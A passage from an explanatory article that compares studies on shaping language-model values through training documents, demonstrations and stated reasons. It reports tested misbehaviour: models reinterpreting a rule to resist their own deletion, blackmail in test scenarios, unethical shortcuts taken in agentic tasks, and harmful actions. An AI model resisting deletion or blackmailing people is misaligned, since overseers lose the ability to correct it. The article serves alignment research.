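| Fine-tuning on answers with worked reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The worked reasoning in the middle row came from the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns to reason about its specification before answering. Training on documents and then fine-tuning on answers alone also did better than fine-tuning with worked reasoning, on both models.

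The advantage of the documents depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a comparable result. At the upper end of that range, however, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions after fine-tuning with worked reasoning alone. The documents made no measurable difference there, but the test was too easy to show whether they still helped.

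No number of cheese labels would close the gap in this way, because every one of them fits both values. But a large and varied set of conversations probably includes some for which rival rules give different answers. In that case the documents reduce the number of labels needed, but enough of the right labels could provide everything the documents do.

Demonstrations can also include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant has a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal and doesn't take it. In tests with similar temptations, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it was more likely to discuss its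 values. Training on the best version of this set reduced the rate to about 3%.

The model therefore learned much more from the same verdicts when they came with reasons, although the new transcripts may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues got results at least as good with a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma. A learner that judged by similarity to stored cases would be unlikely to generalize from these conversations to the test, where the model itself faces the temptation and acts through tools.

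### Reasons compared with extra rules

These results don't show whether reasons help because they are reasons or because they add detail. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third divided the rules into many sub-rules and was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training data.

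Both additions reduced harmful actions. They differed more in how often the models reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm. For example, The Decoder reports that a model might call its own deletion the kind of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent.

| Share of cases in which the model misused a rule | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
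| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A likely explanation is that a rule against irreversible actions can be misread as protecting the model rather than people's ability to correct mistakes. A reason can exclude that misreading even in situations that no sub-rule covers. But the reason has to be fairly specific. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

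In a later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that giving reasons for rules made little difference to models' behaviour. They trained copies of a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, favouring America and preferring the cheeses that Li and colleagues had used. One constitution gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. When asked about their preferences, the models trained on the last two cited the reasons they had learned. Yet all three models did about equally well on tests of misalignment and honesty, and they broke the rules about equally often after further training that rewarded breaking them.

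The reasons may have been less useful in this study. The training included examples for all five rules, so the model didn't need the reasons to work out what a rule required. Loyalty to America was also a rule in every constitution, and it is an indirect reason for not helping people build weapons. Each constitution had only one full training run, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

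One result suggests that the reasons had little influence on cheese choices, even in the model that could state them. Further training often weakened the models' preference for America but left most of their preference for the listed cheeses, and no constitution consistently preserved these preferences better than the others. If a model had based its cheese choices on loyalty to America, the two preferences should have weakened together.

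### Whether the effects last

Developers usually train a model further after teaching it values, often with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As The Decoder points out, Li and colleagues hadn't tested their method against reinforcement learning. OpenAI had tested a related kind of document training two months earlier and found little lasting benefit.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The first trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AI systems face a choice and act well. The second trained on the same number of documents in which the systems act badly, and the third trained on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

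On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version with good examples scored highest and the version with bad examples lowest, as expected. In more varied conversations, the two versions with documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without them. On agentic tests, the average scores didn't differ significantly. Since bad examples sometimes helped as much as good ones, OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved.

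Researchers at Google DeepMind had more success when they adapted the method of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on documents that described Gemini showing a set of desirable traits, and fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated those traits. The tests included a user whose delusions grow over a long conversation and an agent under threat. Fine-tuning helped on every test, and the documents helped on most, often adding to the benefit of fine-tuning.

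It took the Gemini team weeks to get the document training to work. Early versions often damaged the model's other abilities, and the models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them. The team also saw a model learn a shortcut. They wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote conversations in which it did. The model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every example was reasonable, but the set had too few clear requests to rule out "always ask".

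Training on documents about values can lose its effect even when later training has nothing to do with those values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that associated AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning. A model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%, though it was trained on far less text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

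| Study | Subject of the documents | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own specification | Conversations that demonstrate it | Large |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing chosen traits | Conversations that demonstrate them | Positive on most tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about AI systems that behave well | General conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Large and lasting |
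| OpenAI | Fictional AI systems behaving well or badly | Mathematics, coding and question answering | No clear difference on agent tests |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI systems and compassion for animals | Unrelated instructions | Disappeared |

OpenAI's documents included the AI system's reasons for rejecting the alternative, so a lack of reasons can't explain the result. Fiction isn't the problem in itself either, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19% using a large set of fictional stories and documents about the constitution.

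The later training is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues and the Gemini team followed the documents with demonstrations of the same values, which gave the models evidence that the documents described them. OpenAI's later training used problems whose answers had little to do with values, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used instructions of the same kind. Kutasov and colleagues found a lasting effect, but their test was limited because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

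The type of training probably matters too. Baines and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on assignments that fitted both motives. After fine-tuning, a Gemma model with the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than one without them. After reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When they let the model reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but then chose the cheaper crew.

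Another difference is that OpenAI's documents were about AI systems in general, while most of the successful ones named the model or described its own specification. All three of OpenAI's versions also scored well on the multiple-choice questions, which left less room for documents to raise those scores. A useful experiment would add demonstrations between OpenAI's documents and its reasoning training and change nothing else. If the benefit then lasted, the missing demonstrations would be the main explanation for why it faded before, but if it still faded, the main explanation would be the reasoning training.
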